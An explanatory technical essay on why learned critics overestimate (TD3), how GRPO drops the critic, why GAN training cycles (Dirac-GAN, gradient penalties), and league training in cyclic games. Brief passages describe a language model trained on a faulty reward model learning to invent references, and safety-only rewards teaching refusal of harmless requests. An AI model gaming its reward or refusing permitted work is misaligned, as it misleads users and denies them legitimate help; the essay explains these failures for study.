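Suppose two actions are both worth exactly 0, and the critic's estimates of them have independent errors drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but an actor that takes the action with the higher estimate is picking the larger of two random numbers, which averages $1/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about 0.56. This excess over the true value is called overestimation bias, and with ten such actions it would average about 1.54.

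Bootstrapping can turn a small bias into a much larger one. One example is a task where every situation offers the same choice between two worthless actions, and the critic makes fresh errors of the same size at every update. With a discount factor of 0.99, the average estimate $b$ settles where $b = 0.99\,(b + 0.56)$, which gives a value of about 56 even though no action earns any reward.

Researchers had known about this problem since the 1990s in Q-learning, a method that explicitly picks the action with the highest estimate. An actor that climbs the critic's slope never takes such a maximum and only moves a small step at a time. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved that the bias can arise here as well. Their argument compares two small updates of equal length from the same starting policy. One follows the slope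 of the learned critic $\hat Q$ and leads to a policy $\pi_{\text{critic}}$. The other follows the slope of the true value $Q$, which nobody knows in practice, and leads to $\pi_{\text{true}}$. Averaged over situations,

$$\hat Q(\pi_{\text{critic}}) \;\ge\; \hat Q(\pi_{\text{true}}) \;\ge\; Q(\pi_{\text{true}}) \;\ge\; Q(\pi_{\text{critic}}).$$

The first inequality holds because $\pi_{\text{critic}}$ results from the best small step by the critic's estimates. The last holds because $\pi_{\text{true}}$ results from the best small step by the true values. The middle one assumes that the critic doesn't underestimate the value of $\pi_{\text{true}}$ on average. Together, they imply that the critic's estimate for the policy the actor adopts is at least as high as that policy's true value. The argument fails if the critic is pessimistic enough to break the middle inequality, and the paper's remedy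 uses this fact.

They also measured the bias in DDPG, then a leading method for continuous control, on two simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d. During a million steps of training, they averaged the critic's estimates across 10,000 situations. To estimate the true value, they ran the current policy for 1,000 episodes and averaged the discounted rewards it collected. The critic's estimates were clearly too high on both robots.

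Fujimoto and colleagues describe a feedback loop that can compound bias even if a single update adds very little. The critic overrates a poor action, the actor moves towards it, and the overrated value then enters the critic's targets for earlier situations. This raises their estimated value too, which draws the actor further in the wrong direction. The actor doesn't have to aim at fooling the critic for this to happen. It reaches overrated actions the same way it reaches good ones, by following the slope of the critic's estimates.

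### Slowing the loop down

Fujimoto and colleagues built a method called TD3 (Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic policy gradient) to weaken this loop. Two of its parts control timing.

The first is a target network, a slowly changing copy of the critic that earlier methods also used. The critic's training targets use the copy's estimates, and after each update the copy moves a small fraction $\tau$ of the way towards the current critic. TD3 uses $\tau = 0.005$, so a sudden error in the critic reaches the targets only gradually.

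One of their experiments on Hopper separates the critic's own instability from the instability that the actor adds. They trained critics using targets from a slowly updated copy of the critic, a faster one, or no copy. When the policy was fixed, the estimates were more volatile without a copy, but all the versions reached similar values. When the policy was also learning from the critic, the estimates diverged if the targets changed quickly. Fast-changing targets therefore caused divergence only when the actor was also exploiting the critic's errors.

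This led to the second part, delayed policy updates. TD3 updates the actor once for every two critic updates, so that the critic can reduce its errors before the actor responds to them. This is a simple case of two-speed learning, which also matters for generative adversarial networks. Gao, Chao and colleagues (2021) reach a related conclusion in *Error Controlled Actor-Critic Method to Reinforcement Learning*. They derive an upper bound on the critic's error that shrinks as successive policies become more similar, and they penalize changing the policy too much at once.

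TD3 also adds a little random noise to the action used to compute the critic's target. This averages the estimate over nearby actions, so a narrow false peak affects the target less.

### Taking the lower of two critics

The best-known part of TD3 directly addresses the bias. An older idea, double Q-learning, uses one critic to pick the action and another to estimate its value. In the example with two worthless actions, the second critic's error is independent of the choice, so its estimate of the chosen action's value averages 0 and the bias disappears.

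Real critics are not independent, however. Fujimoto and colleagues' two critics learned from the same stored experience and used each other's estimates in their targets, so some overestimation remained. Their solution, clipped double Q-learning, trains both critics towards the lower of the two estimates:

$$y = r + \gamma \min\bigl(Q_1(s',a'),\; Q_2(s',a')\bigr)$$

Here $a'$ is the action the policy would take next, and both estimates come from target networks.

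In the two-action example, this rule overcorrects. The target depends on three independent errors: the first critic's errors for the two actions and the second critic's error for the chosen action. The target's error is either the larger of the first critic's two errors or the second critic's error, whichever is lower. One time in three, the second critic's error is the smallest of the three, so the target uses it, and the smallest of three standard normal numbers averages about −0.85. Otherwise the target uses the middle number, which averages 0. The overall average is −0.85/3, or about −0.28, so the rule turns an overestimate of 0.56 into an underestimate half that size.

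Fujimoto and colleagues argue that an underestimate is much less harmful than an overestimate, because the actor avoids actions with low estimates and so doesn't spread the error. They tested this by removing one part of TD3 at a time. The scores below are average returns at the end of training, over ten runs of a million steps each.

| Simulated robot | Full TD3 | Without the lower-of-two rule | Without delayed policy updates |
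|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,533 | 9,793 | 9,591 |
| Hopper | 3,305 | 1,838 | 2,407 |
| Walker2d | 4,565 | 2,579 | 4,696 |
| Ant | 4,185 | 850 | 3,754 |

Using the lower of two critics' value estimates accounts for most of the performance on Ant, a four-legged robot, but makes almost no difference on HalfCheetah. Adding this rule alone to a tuned version of DDPG, however, lowered HalfCheetah's score from 8,401 to 6,470 and raised Ant's from 564 to 3,819.

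The fall on HalfCheetah shows that pessimism can reduce performance. If the critic overrates an action, the actor tries it and the rewards reveal the mistake, but if the critic underrates a good action, the actor avoids it and collects little evidence that could correct the estimate. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) goes further than Fujimoto and colleagues would, citing earlier work to argue that the underestimation in double Q-learning can slow learning and hurt performance more than overestimation does.

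### What newer work has changed

Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, give a formula that puts the lower-of-two rule on a scale with its alternatives:

$$Q_\beta = \text{mean of the critics} - \beta \times \text{standard deviation of the critics}$$

If two critics give 3 and 7, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 2. Setting $\beta = 1$ gives 3, the lower estimate, and $\beta = 0$ gives the plain average. In the two-action example, with the first critic choosing, the average overestimates by 0.28, the minimum underestimates by 0.28, and $\beta = 0.5$ is exactly right. But the right $\beta$ depends on the number of actions and on how closely the critics' errors agree, which nobody knows in advance for a real robot.

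Nauman and colleagues tested 64 designs on 14 simulated tasks and found that general techniques for stabilising neural networks often worked better than deliberate pessimism. One such technique, layer normalisation, rescales the signals inside a network to a standard size. It reduced overestimation more than methods designed for that purpose. Adding the lower-of-two rule to agents that already used such techniques often made them worse. Results varied by task, however, and layer normalisation worked very well on tasks with simulated dogs but poorly on a set of tasks in which a robot arm handles objects.

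In *FastTD3*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained simulated humanoid robots without layer normalisation and found that using the lower of two critics' estimates generally worked better than using their average. Later that year, in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, the same group added layer normalisation and found that the average worked better. This is probably because an unrestricted network can give extreme estimates for unfamiliar actions, and taking the minimum guards against them. Once layer normalisation prevents most of these extremes, taking the minimum only adds pessimism.

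*FlashSAC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tries to reduce the errors at their source. It restricts the size of the critic's weights, internal signals and gradients to limit how much errors can grow. It also makes only two updates for every 1,024 new steps of experience, which means fewer rounds of bootstrapping, and compensates with larger networks and more data per update. Across more than 60 simulated tasks, the paper reports better results than PPO, the usual method for training robots in simulation, with the largest gains on complicated bodies such as dexterous hands.

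Other researchers keep the pessimism but adjust how much of it to apply:

- *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) lowers the target in proportion to the critic's uncertainty.
- Hwang and Hong (2025), in *Moderate Actor-Critic Methods*, blend the ordinary estimate with a deliberately low one, using an adjustable weight.
- *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (2025) pairs pessimistic critics with two actors, whose more optimistic exploration counters the underestimation.

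Overestimation can still be a problem. *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) describes a method whose critic predicts a range of possible returns and drops the highest ones from its targets. Performance fell substantially without that step. The evidence is against using one fixed rule for every critic, but a critic still needs some protection against overestimation when the actor is trained to maximize its estimates.

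### Why many language-model methods drop the critic

For several years, the standard method for training language models on a reward was PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), an actor-critic method. Its critic estimates the advantage of each token (piece of text). PPO then divides the new policy's probability for that token by the old policy's. Once this ratio has moved more than a set limit, typically 20%, away from 1 in the direction the advantage favours, PPO stops using that token to push the policy further.

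This takes a lot of memory. De Oliveira and colleagues count four models: the policy, the critic, the reward model and a frozen copy of the original policy that keeps training from drifting too far. The policy and the critic use the most memory because both are learning, and each needs extra room for its updates. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, removing the critic saves close to half of a training run's memory.

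GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) makes that saving by having the policy write a group of answers to the same prompt. If answer $i$ gets reward $R_i$, its advantage is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}.$$

Suppose two of eight answers to a mathematics problem are correct, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. According to *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026), this method differs from PPO only in how it calculates the advantage.

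Developers can do this because a language model's critic supplies a baseline, and training doesn't use the critic's gradient to update the model. As the table of baselines showed, a crude baseline can still give the right average update. The group mean includes the reward of the answer being scored, so the two aren't quite independent, but this only shrinks every update by the same factor. Dividing by the standard deviation introduces a bias because it gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all the answers get the same reward. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves out the division.

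GRPO does lose detail, because every token in an answer gets the same advantage. A sound first step in a failed proof gets the same penalty as the mistake that ruined it. This matters more in control tasks, where one episode may contain hundreds of separate decisions. De Oliveira and colleagues compared PPO with several critic-free methods, including GRPO, on five such tasks. PPO did substantially better on all of them except CartPole, a version of the cart and pole, where PPO often reached the maximum score and then got worse. They grouped episodes that happened to run in parallel, which gives a weaker comparison than grouping several answers to one prompt. The results therefore show that GRPO's success with text doesn't automatically carry over to robots, but not that language models need a critic.

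GRPO has no critic errors to exploit, but errors in its rewards can still be exploited. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that these rewards still come from a verifier or a reward model. Suppose a reward model gives three honest answers 0.5 each and a fourth answer 0.9 because it cites invented references. The fourth gets an advantage of +1.73 and the honest ones get −0.58, so training makes invented references more common. Subtracting the group mean cancels only the errors that all the answers share. Overrating every answer by 0.2 changes nothing, but an error that favours one answer changes the update. Keeping the critic wouldn't help, because a critic learns to predict the reward model's score, including the points for invented references. GRPO can therefore over-optimise a faulty reward model just as PPO can.

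## Why does adversarial training cycle instead of settling?

In a generative adversarial network, gradient descent can move the two networks in circles around the correct equilibrium, so they never reach it. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) shows this in an example with only two parameters.

### The Dirac-GAN

All the real data in this example sit at the point 0 on a line. The generator puts all its samples at one point, $\theta$, so training should move $\theta$ to 0. The discriminator gives a point $x$ the score $\psi x$, where $\psi$ is the slope. A high score here means "generated", the reverse of the convention in earlier sections. The name Dirac-GAN comes from the Dirac distribution, which puts all its probability on a single point.

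The real point always scores 0, and the generated point scores $\psi\theta$. In the simplest version, this score is also the loss. Training the discriminator raises $\psi\theta$, and training the generator lowers it. The gradient of $\psi\theta$ is $\psi$ with respect to $\theta$, and $\theta$ with respect to $\psi$, so one round of training with step size $h$ is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - h\psi, \qquad \psi \leftarrow \psi + h\theta.$$

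The only Nash equilibrium is $\theta=\psi=0$, with the generator on the data and the discriminator flat.

Suppose the generator starts at $\theta=1$ and the discriminator starts flat. The generated point is to the right of the real one, so the discriminator tilts upwards to the right, and this tilt pushes the generator left. The tilt keeps growing as long as the generator is to the right of 0, so it is steepest when the generator reaches 0, and the generator overshoots. The discriminator has to flatten before it can tilt the other way, and by then the generator is about as far to the left as it once was to the right. The same process then repeats in the opposite direction.

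If both players step at the same moment with $h=0.1$, the pair $(\theta,\psi)$ goes from (1, 0) to (1, 0.1), then to (0.99, 0.2) and (0.97, 0.299). To find the distance from the equilibrium, square the two update rules and add them. The cross terms cancel, which leaves

$$\theta_{\text{new}}^2+\psi_{\text{new}}^2 = (1+h^2)\,(\theta^2+\psi^2).$$

The distance grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1.01}$, or about 0.5%, at every step, and after 100 steps it is 1.64 times what it was. One lap takes about 63 steps and ends 37% further out. Smaller steps slow this growth but don't stop it. With $h=0.01$, a lap takes about 628 steps and still ends 3% further out. The pair stays on a circle only if the steps are infinitely small.

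The outward drift disappears if the players take turns, so that the discriminator responds to the generator's new position. The quantity $\theta^2+\psi^2-h\theta\psi$ then stays constant, and the pair moves around a nearly circular ellipse. Starting from (1, 0), its distance from the equilibrium stays between 0.98 and 1.03. Mescheder and colleagues also simulated alternating steps and saw stable cycles with no sign of convergence.

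### What the eigenvalues measure

Nobody can follow the path of a network with millions of parameters by hand, so researchers look at what one round of training does near the equilibrium. There, a round approximately multiplies the distances of all the parameters from their equilibrium values by a fixed matrix. For simultaneous steps in the Dirac-GAN, this matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -h\\ h & 1\end{pmatrix}, \quad\text{with eigenvalues } 1 \pm hi.$$

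An eigenvalue is a factor by which a matrix stretches or shrinks one of its special directions. A complex eigenvalue means the matrix also rotates. The size of $1\pm hi$ is $\sqrt{1+h^2}$, the growth per step found above, and the imaginary part produces the circling. Training that starts close enough to the equilibrium converges if every eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in size, and it generally fails to converge if any is larger. Alternating steps give eigenvalues of size exactly 1, so the eigenvalues alone don't determine whether training converges.

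It is often easier to leave out the step size and study the direction of movement. The real part of each eigenvalue $\mu$ then measures the pull towards the equilibrium (if negative) or away from it (if positive), and the imaginary part measures the speed of circling. The Dirac-GAN's eigenvalues are $\mu=\pm i$, so it circles the equilibrium with no pull towards or away from it.

Even with some pull toward the equilibrium, fast circling can make training impractical by requiring small steps. If $\mu=-a\pm bi$, where $a$ is the strength of the pull and $b$ is the circling speed, simultaneous training converges only for step sizes below $2a/(a^2+b^2)$. For $a=0.01$ and $b=1$, the limit is about 0.02.

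### Adding friction with a gradient penalty

The Dirac-GAN keeps circling because nothing pushes the discriminator back to a slope of zero. Even when the generator is at 0, every slope gives the same loss, so a tilted discriminator stays tilted and pushes the generator off the data again.

A zero-centred gradient penalty makes any slope costly. The version that Mescheder and colleagues call $R_1$ adds this to the discriminator's loss:

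$$R_1 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\bigl[\|\nabla_x D(x)\|^2\bigr]$$

Here $\nabla_x D(x)$ is the slope of the discriminator's score at a real picture $x$, and $\gamma$ (unrelated to the discount factor of the same name) sets the strength of the penalty. A second version, $R_2$, measures the slope at generated pictures instead. In the Dirac-GAN both reduce to $\gamma\psi^2/2$, and the discriminator's update becomes

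$$\psi \leftarrow \psi + h(\theta - \gamma\psi).$$

The extra term damps the oscillation, as friction does on a pendulum. In *Understanding and Stabilizing GANs' Training Dynamics using Control Theory*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2020) use control theory to analyse the Dirac-GAN and stabilise it with negative feedback. Their feedback penalises the discriminator's squared output rather than its slope, but in this example it adds the same term.

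With the penalty, the eigenvalues are

$$\mu = -\frac{\gamma}{2}\pm\sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4}-1}.$$

The real part is negative for every positive $\gamma$, so the circle becomes an inward spiral. The table gives the results of 100 steps of size 0.1, starting from (1, 0).

| Training rule | Size of largest eigenvalue per step | Distance after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous, no penalty | 1.005 | 1.64 |
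| Alternating, no penalty | 1 | 1.02 |
| Simultaneous, $\gamma=1$ | 0.954 | 0.008 |
| Simultaneous, $\gamma=2$ | 0.900 | 0.0004 |
| Simultaneous, $\gamma=10$ | 0.990 | 0.37 |

At $\gamma=2$ the imaginary part vanishes and the pair stops circling. A much stronger penalty keeps the discriminator so flat that the generator receives almost no gradient, and progress becomes slow again.

The target of zero matters because a penalty that pulls the slope towards a fixed value above zero, as a common one for Wasserstein networks does, keeps the scoring network pushing the generator even after it has reached the data. Mescheder and colleagues prove that neither this version nor the original Wasserstein method converges on the Dirac-GAN if the scoring network takes a fixed number of steps per round. Yet the penalised version did well on real photographs, which they call surprising. One of their explanations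 is that it circles close enough to the equilibrium to produce good pictures.

Mescheder and colleagues also prove that, for networks in general, training with $R_1$ or $R_2$ converges if it starts close enough to the equilibrium and the steps are small enough. They assume that the generator can match the data exactly and that the discriminator can detect any small departure from them. In an experiment on all 1,000 ImageNet categories, training without a penalty soon ended in mode collapse, while training with $R_1$ stayed stable. This supports using the penalty but doesn't show that the networks reached an equilibrium, which the researchers had no reliable way to measure for large images.

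### When training settles without a penalty

Some generative adversarial networks converge without a penalty, usually because something else flattens the discriminator. Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter proved in 2017 that this happens, under some further conditions, when the real and generated data both spread over the whole space. If real points are scattered on both sides of 0 and the generator matches them, a tilted discriminator is confidently wrong about many of them. The usual logarithmic loss is large for confident mistakes, so training flattens the discriminator. Adding random noise to the data has the same effect.

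Photographs don't spread out like this. They fill only a thin sliver of the space of possible images, and the discriminator's output can slope in directions that lead off the sliver without misjudging any photograph. Mescheder and colleagues add that data lying very close to such a sliver can meet the theorem's condition, but the pull toward equilibrium is then so weak that training needs tiny steps.

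Whether training converges also depends on the form of the discriminator. If its score is $\psi e^x$ instead of $\psi x$, the real point at 0 scores $\psi$, so the loss now penalizes any nonzero $\psi$ and training converges. Training can also converge with a curved discriminator, $\psi_1x^2+\psi_2x$, if $\psi_1$ is positive. The score then forms a valley with its lowest point at the data, and the generator moves toward that point. Mescheder and colleagues say it isn't clear when solutions like these exist for high-dimensional data.

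Moving the data can change whether training settles. Xu and colleagues put the real point at 1 and kept the straight-line discriminator. The original logarithmic loss then settles, because a tilted discriminator gives the real point a score other than zero. The Wasserstein loss still cycles, because it depends only on the difference between the two scores. With neural networks, however, all four losses they compared were unstable without feedback, including the two that settle in the small example.

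The variant loss that Goodfellow and colleagues recommended for stronger gradients brings the Dirac-GAN to its equilibrium if the steps are infinitely small. The distance to the equilibrium shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{t}$, so cutting it tenfold takes about a hundred times as long. With simultaneous steps of any fixed size, training is still unstable near the equilibrium.

### A test of the theory in 2025

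Huang and colleagues used this theory to design a simpler generative adversarial network, with a loss that addresses mode collapse as well as cycling. With an ordinary loss, the generator can succeed by moving all its samples just past a single boundary. A relativistic loss, taken from earlier work, instead compares each generated picture with a real one, using the difference $D(\text{generated})-D(\text{real})$. Earlier researchers had shown that this loss has no local minima in which the generator leaves out part of the data.

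That result doesn't guarantee that gradient descent finds a good solution. In the Dirac-GAN, the real point always scores 0, so subtracting its score changes nothing, and the generator and discriminator follow the same circle as before. Huang and colleagues use this to prove that the relativistic loss doesn't always converge by itself. They then extend the earlier proof to show that it converges near the equilibrium when either $R_1$ or $R_2$ is added.

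The loss was tested on pictures that each combine three handwritten digits, which gives 1,000 equally common kinds. A digit classifier trained beforehand counted how many kinds the generator produced. The last column gives the KL divergence from an even spread across the kinds, so lower is better.

| Loss | Penalty | Kinds produced | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relativistic | $R_1$ and $R_2$ | 1,000 | 0.078 |
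| Ordinary | $R_1$ and $R_2$ | 693 | 0.927 |
| Relativistic | $R_1$ only | training diverged | – |
| Ordinary | $R_1$ only | training diverged | – |

The runs with $R_1$ alone failed even though the theorem covers them. For the relativistic loss, varying the penalty's strength from 0.1 to 100 didn't help. Huang and colleagues point out that the theorem applies only near the equilibrium, and training starts far from it. Early on, a powerful discriminator can be flat at every photograph and extremely steep at the generated pictures, where $R_1$ doesn't apply, and its gradients there explode. Using both penalties prevents this.

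The new loss improved image quality mostly indirectly. In short comparison runs on faces, StyleGAN2 had a Fréchet inception distance of 7.52, which rose to 12.46 when Huang and colleagues removed its many special techniques. Adding the new loss lowered it only to 11.65. Modernising the networks then lowered it to 7.05, and they credit the stable loss with making that redesign possible. They haven't tested the design on high-resolution ImageNet images or text-to-image generation.

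### Learning at two speeds

Another way to stop two learners from cycling is to make one learn much faster than the other. Vijay Konda and John Tsitsiklis published a proof in 2000 that this works for actor-critic methods, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) outlines the result. Both learners use step sizes that shrink over time, but the actor's shrink faster, so the ratio of the actor's step size to the critic's approaches zero. The policy then changes so slowly that the critic is in effect learning the values of an almost fixed policy, which is a problem with a definite answer. The critic also adjusts so quickly that the actor is in effect learning from a critic that has already finished learning.

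Konda and Tsitsiklis also require a compatible critic, one whose form matches the policy's, so that whatever the critic can't represent doesn't bias the actor's gradient. Under these conditions the gradient of the expected reward goes to zero, so no small change to the actor gives a first-order improvement, though a very different policy might still be much better.

*A Finite Time Analysis of Two Time-Scale Actor Critic Methods* (2020) works out how much slower the actor should learn than the critic. The actor's step size shrinks as $1/t^{\sigma}$ and the critic's as $1/t^{\nu}$, with $\nu<\sigma$. One term in the bound on the critic's average squared error comes from the actor's drift and shrinks as $1/t^{2(\sigma-\nu)}$. With $\sigma=0.6$ and $\nu=0.4$, this term falls to about 0.004 of its starting size after a million steps. With the same $\nu$ but $\sigma=0.45$, the actor is nearly as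 fast as the critic, and the term falls only to about 0.25 of its starting size.

The actor can be the fast learner instead of the critic. *Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?* (2022) analyses this arrangement, in which the actor finds nearly optimal actions for the current value estimates and the slow critic then moves towards the values those actions imply. This resembles value iteration, a classic method for solving decision problems, and it also comes close to the right values.

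The Dirac-GAN violates the condition that such proofs rely on. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) states the underlying theorem, which requires the fast learner to have a single stable equilibrium for each position of the slow learner, and this equilibrium to change continuously as the slow learner moves. A fast discriminator in the Dirac-GAN has no such equilibrium. When the generator is at 0.5, increasing the slope always increases $\psi\theta$, so no slope is best, and when the generator is at 0, all slopes are equally good.

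Slowing the generator by a factor $\varepsilon$ therefore only changes the shape of the path. With small steps, $\theta^2+\varepsilon\psi^2$ stays constant, so the circle becomes an ellipse. At $\varepsilon=1/100$, a lap takes ten times as long and the discriminator becomes ten times as steep. Mescheder and colleagues tried training at two speeds on the Dirac-GAN and saw no sign of convergence.

Limiting the discriminator's slope, as the Wasserstein method does, gives the discriminator a best response, but that response jumps from −1 to 1 as the generator crosses 0. Mescheder and colleagues think that training the two networks at different speeds might still be enough to make the Wasserstein version converge. The zero-centred penalty removes the jump. With it, the discriminator's best slope is $\theta/\gamma$, which is unique and changes smoothly. A slow generator that follows this slope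 moves by $-\theta/\gamma$, straight towards the data.

### When every strategy has a counter

Friction can't stop every cycle, because in some games always playing the best response to the current opponent still produces one. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to rock is paper, to paper is scissors, and to scissors is rock. A system that repeatedly trains until it always beats its latest version will therefore return to its starting option after three rounds. The only equilibrium is to play each option a third of the time.

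Games like this are non-transitive, meaning A can beat B and B can beat C without A beating C. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019), Balduzzi and colleagues show how to split the results of a symmetric zero-sum game into a part that comes from a rating for each player, as in chess rankings, and a part that is purely cyclic. Suppose three game-playing programs have these average winning margins in points.

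| Program | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average, including a draw with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +4 | −1 | +1 |
| B | −4 | 0 | +4 | 0 |
| C | +1 | −4 | 0 | −1 |

The averages are the ratings, and they predict that A beats B by 1, B beats C by 1 and A beats C by 2. The remainder is a pure cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 3 points. A has the best rating but loses to C, which has the worst. At the equilibrium, a player would use A and C four-ninths of the time each, and B one-ninth of the time.

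Training against the latest opponent makes steady progress when ratings account for nearly all of the results, but not in this example. Starting from A, the learner can win only by becoming C, which beats A but lowers the learner's average result from +1 to −1. The next round leads to B, and the one after that back to A.

Game theory has a remedy for cycling called fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951. Each player responds to everything the opponent has done so far, not just its latest move. If the opponent has played rock five times, paper three times and scissors twice, the best response is paper, which would have won five of those rounds and lost two. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that in two-player zero-sum games with finitely many options, the long-run frequencies of the moves approach an equilibrium, although the moves themselves may keep cycling.

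Averaging also helps when gradient descent circles. *On Convergence and Stability of GANs* (Kodali, Abernethy and colleagues, 2017) treats adversarial training as a repeated game. If the loss is convex for the player that minimises it and concave for the other, and both players use suitable learning rules, the averages of their parameters approach an equilibrium. In the Dirac-GAN with alternating steps, for example, the average position over many laps is (0, 0). This guarantee doesn't hold for deep networks, although Mescheder and colleagues got slightly better pictures from a running average of the generator's weights.

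### Training against a population

Averaging the weights of a network that plays rock and one that plays paper doesn't produce a network that mixes the two moves. Developers can instead keep copies of old players and draw training opponents from them, so that a new player has to handle strategies the latest opponent no longer uses. Balduzzi and colleagues train a population in which each player concentrates on the opponents it already beats or draws with. They aim for a varied set of specialists because a cyclic game may have no single best player.

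The best-known large example is AlphaStar, a program that DeepMind built to play the strategy game StarCraft II. The game has many armies and tactics that counter one another, so it is easy for a learner to go round in circles. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe the training in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019). They first trained networks to imitate human games, and then put them into a league with three kinds of player:

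- Main agents trained against themselves and against past players from the whole league, with more games against the opponents that they found hardest to beat.
- Main exploiters trained against the main agents to find their weaknesses. They didn't need to be good all-round players.
- League exploiters trained against the whole league, to find weaknesses that all its members shared.

The main agents met copies of the exploiters in later training, so they had to defend against tricks that had worked before. The finished program ranked above 99.8% of active human players on the game's official server. When Vinyals and colleagues compared training methods, plain self-play produced players that had high ratings but had partly forgotten how to beat their own earlier versions.

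A league protects only against strategies that some member has found, and it takes far more computing than a single pair of learners. Researchers have since applied the idea to language models, where an attacker can train against several defenders at once.

### Why a falling loss doesn't show progress

In ordinary training, a falling loss on fresh data is good evidence of improvement, but in the Dirac-GAN it is very weak evidence. As the pair goes round the circle, the generator's loss $\psi\theta$ rises and falls twice per lap. With steps of 0.1, the loss falls steadily from 0.5 to −0.5 over a stretch of about 16 steps. Over the same stretch, the generator moves from 0.7 to −0.7, passing through the right answer and ending as far from the data as it started.

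Kodali and colleagues similarly argue that in full-sized networks the discriminator falls short of its best response, so the generator doesn't steadily reduce a divergence. The loss becomes more informative as the evaluator gets closer to its best response. This may be why the loss tracked picture quality in the Wasserstein experiments, where the scoring network took extra training steps. Scores from a language-model judge can also be uninformative when the judge trains alongside the model it scores, because they can rise and fall in a sawtooth while the quality of the model's answers changes quite differently.

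Researchers therefore have to measure progress with something that doesn't learn along with the two players. Mescheder and colleagues used two-dimensional data, for which they could estimate the distance between the generated and real distributions. Huang and colleagues counted digits with a classifier that wasn't part of the training, and AlphaStar's developers tested it in games against people. For a game-playing system, a fixed panel of varied opponents would reveal the fall from +1 to −1 that a win over the previous version doesn't reveal. Developers can't use the panel in training, and if they use it to choose between many versions, they need another panel for the final check.

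## What goes wrong when the evaluator is too strong?

A system learns from differences between the scores of its outputs. If the evaluator gives every output the same low score, those differences disappear and learning slows or stops. This usually wastes training or, if a language model is rewarded only for safety, teaches it to refuse harmless requests. Developers can detect these failures, which don't involve hidden misbehaviour, by tracking how much the scores vary and how often the model refuses harmless requests.

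### Why confident rejection weakens the gradient

Early in training, the discriminator easily rejects the generator's pictures. The last step of its calculation turns an unrestricted number $\ell$, called the logit, into a probability:

$$D = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\ell}}, \qquad \frac{dD}{d\ell} = D(1-D).$$

A logit of 0 gives a probability of one half, and a logit of −6.9 gives 0.001. In the original game, the generator tries to lower $\log(1-D)$. The variant that Goodfellow and colleagues recommend, now called the non-saturating loss, lowers $-\log D$ instead. By the chain rule,

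$$\frac{d}{d\ell}\log(1-D) = -D, \qquad \frac{d}{d\ell}\bigl(-\log D\bigr) = -(1-D).$$

Both losses push the logit up, but with different strengths.

| Discriminator's output $D$ | Gradient size, original loss | Gradient size, non-saturating loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With the original loss, the least convincing pictures therefore produce the weakest corrections. The non-saturating loss reverses this, but it changes only one factor in the generator's gradient. Another factor is how steeply the logit changes with the pixels of the generated picture. If that slope is near zero, the generator still learns almost nothing.

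### When a perfect discriminator exists

Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) argue in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* that a perfect discriminator usually exists, even when the generated pictures look good. Suppose a generator turns 100 random numbers into a 64-by-64 colour picture, which has 12,288 pixel values. Its pictures can vary in at most 100 independent directions, so they fill only a thin region of the space of possible pictures, as photographs do.

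If there is a gap between the two regions, a discriminator can output 1 on and around all the photographs, 0 on and around all the generated pictures, and change smoothly in between. This discriminator classifies every picture correctly, but its output is constant around each generated picture, so small changes to the pixels don't affect it and the gradient is zero.

The argument still works if the regions cross. Two curves drawn at random on a sheet of paper may meet at a few points, but they almost never run on top of each other. A random sample has zero probability of landing on a crossing, so a discriminator can still classify samples correctly with probability 1 and have constant output around almost every sample.

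A real discriminator only approximates this perfect one. If $\varepsilon$ limits the error in its output and slope, the generator's gradient under the original loss is smaller than

$$M\,\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon},$$

where $M$ measures how strongly the generated pictures respond to the generator's weights. The better the discriminator, the smaller this limit.

To test this, Arjovsky and Bottou trained DCGAN, a standard image generator at the time, for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data. They then froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. Its accuracy sometimes reached 100% in fewer than 50 steps, even against the generator trained for 25 passes, which already produced good pictures. After 4,000 steps of discriminator training, the generator's gradient under the original loss had shrunk by a factor of up to 100,000.

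They also object to the non-saturating loss. When the two distributions overlap and the discriminator is optimal, its gradient equals the gradient of

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{gen}}\,\|\,p_{\text{data}}) - 2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{gen}}, p_{\text{data}}).$$

Because of the minus sign, the second term alone would push the distributions apart, but it doesn't necessarily reverse the update. For the generator that makes 80% cats when the data contain equal numbers of cats and dogs, the first term pushes away from cats with strength 1.39 and the second pushes back with strength 0.77. The net push is 0.62 away from cats, which is the right direction.

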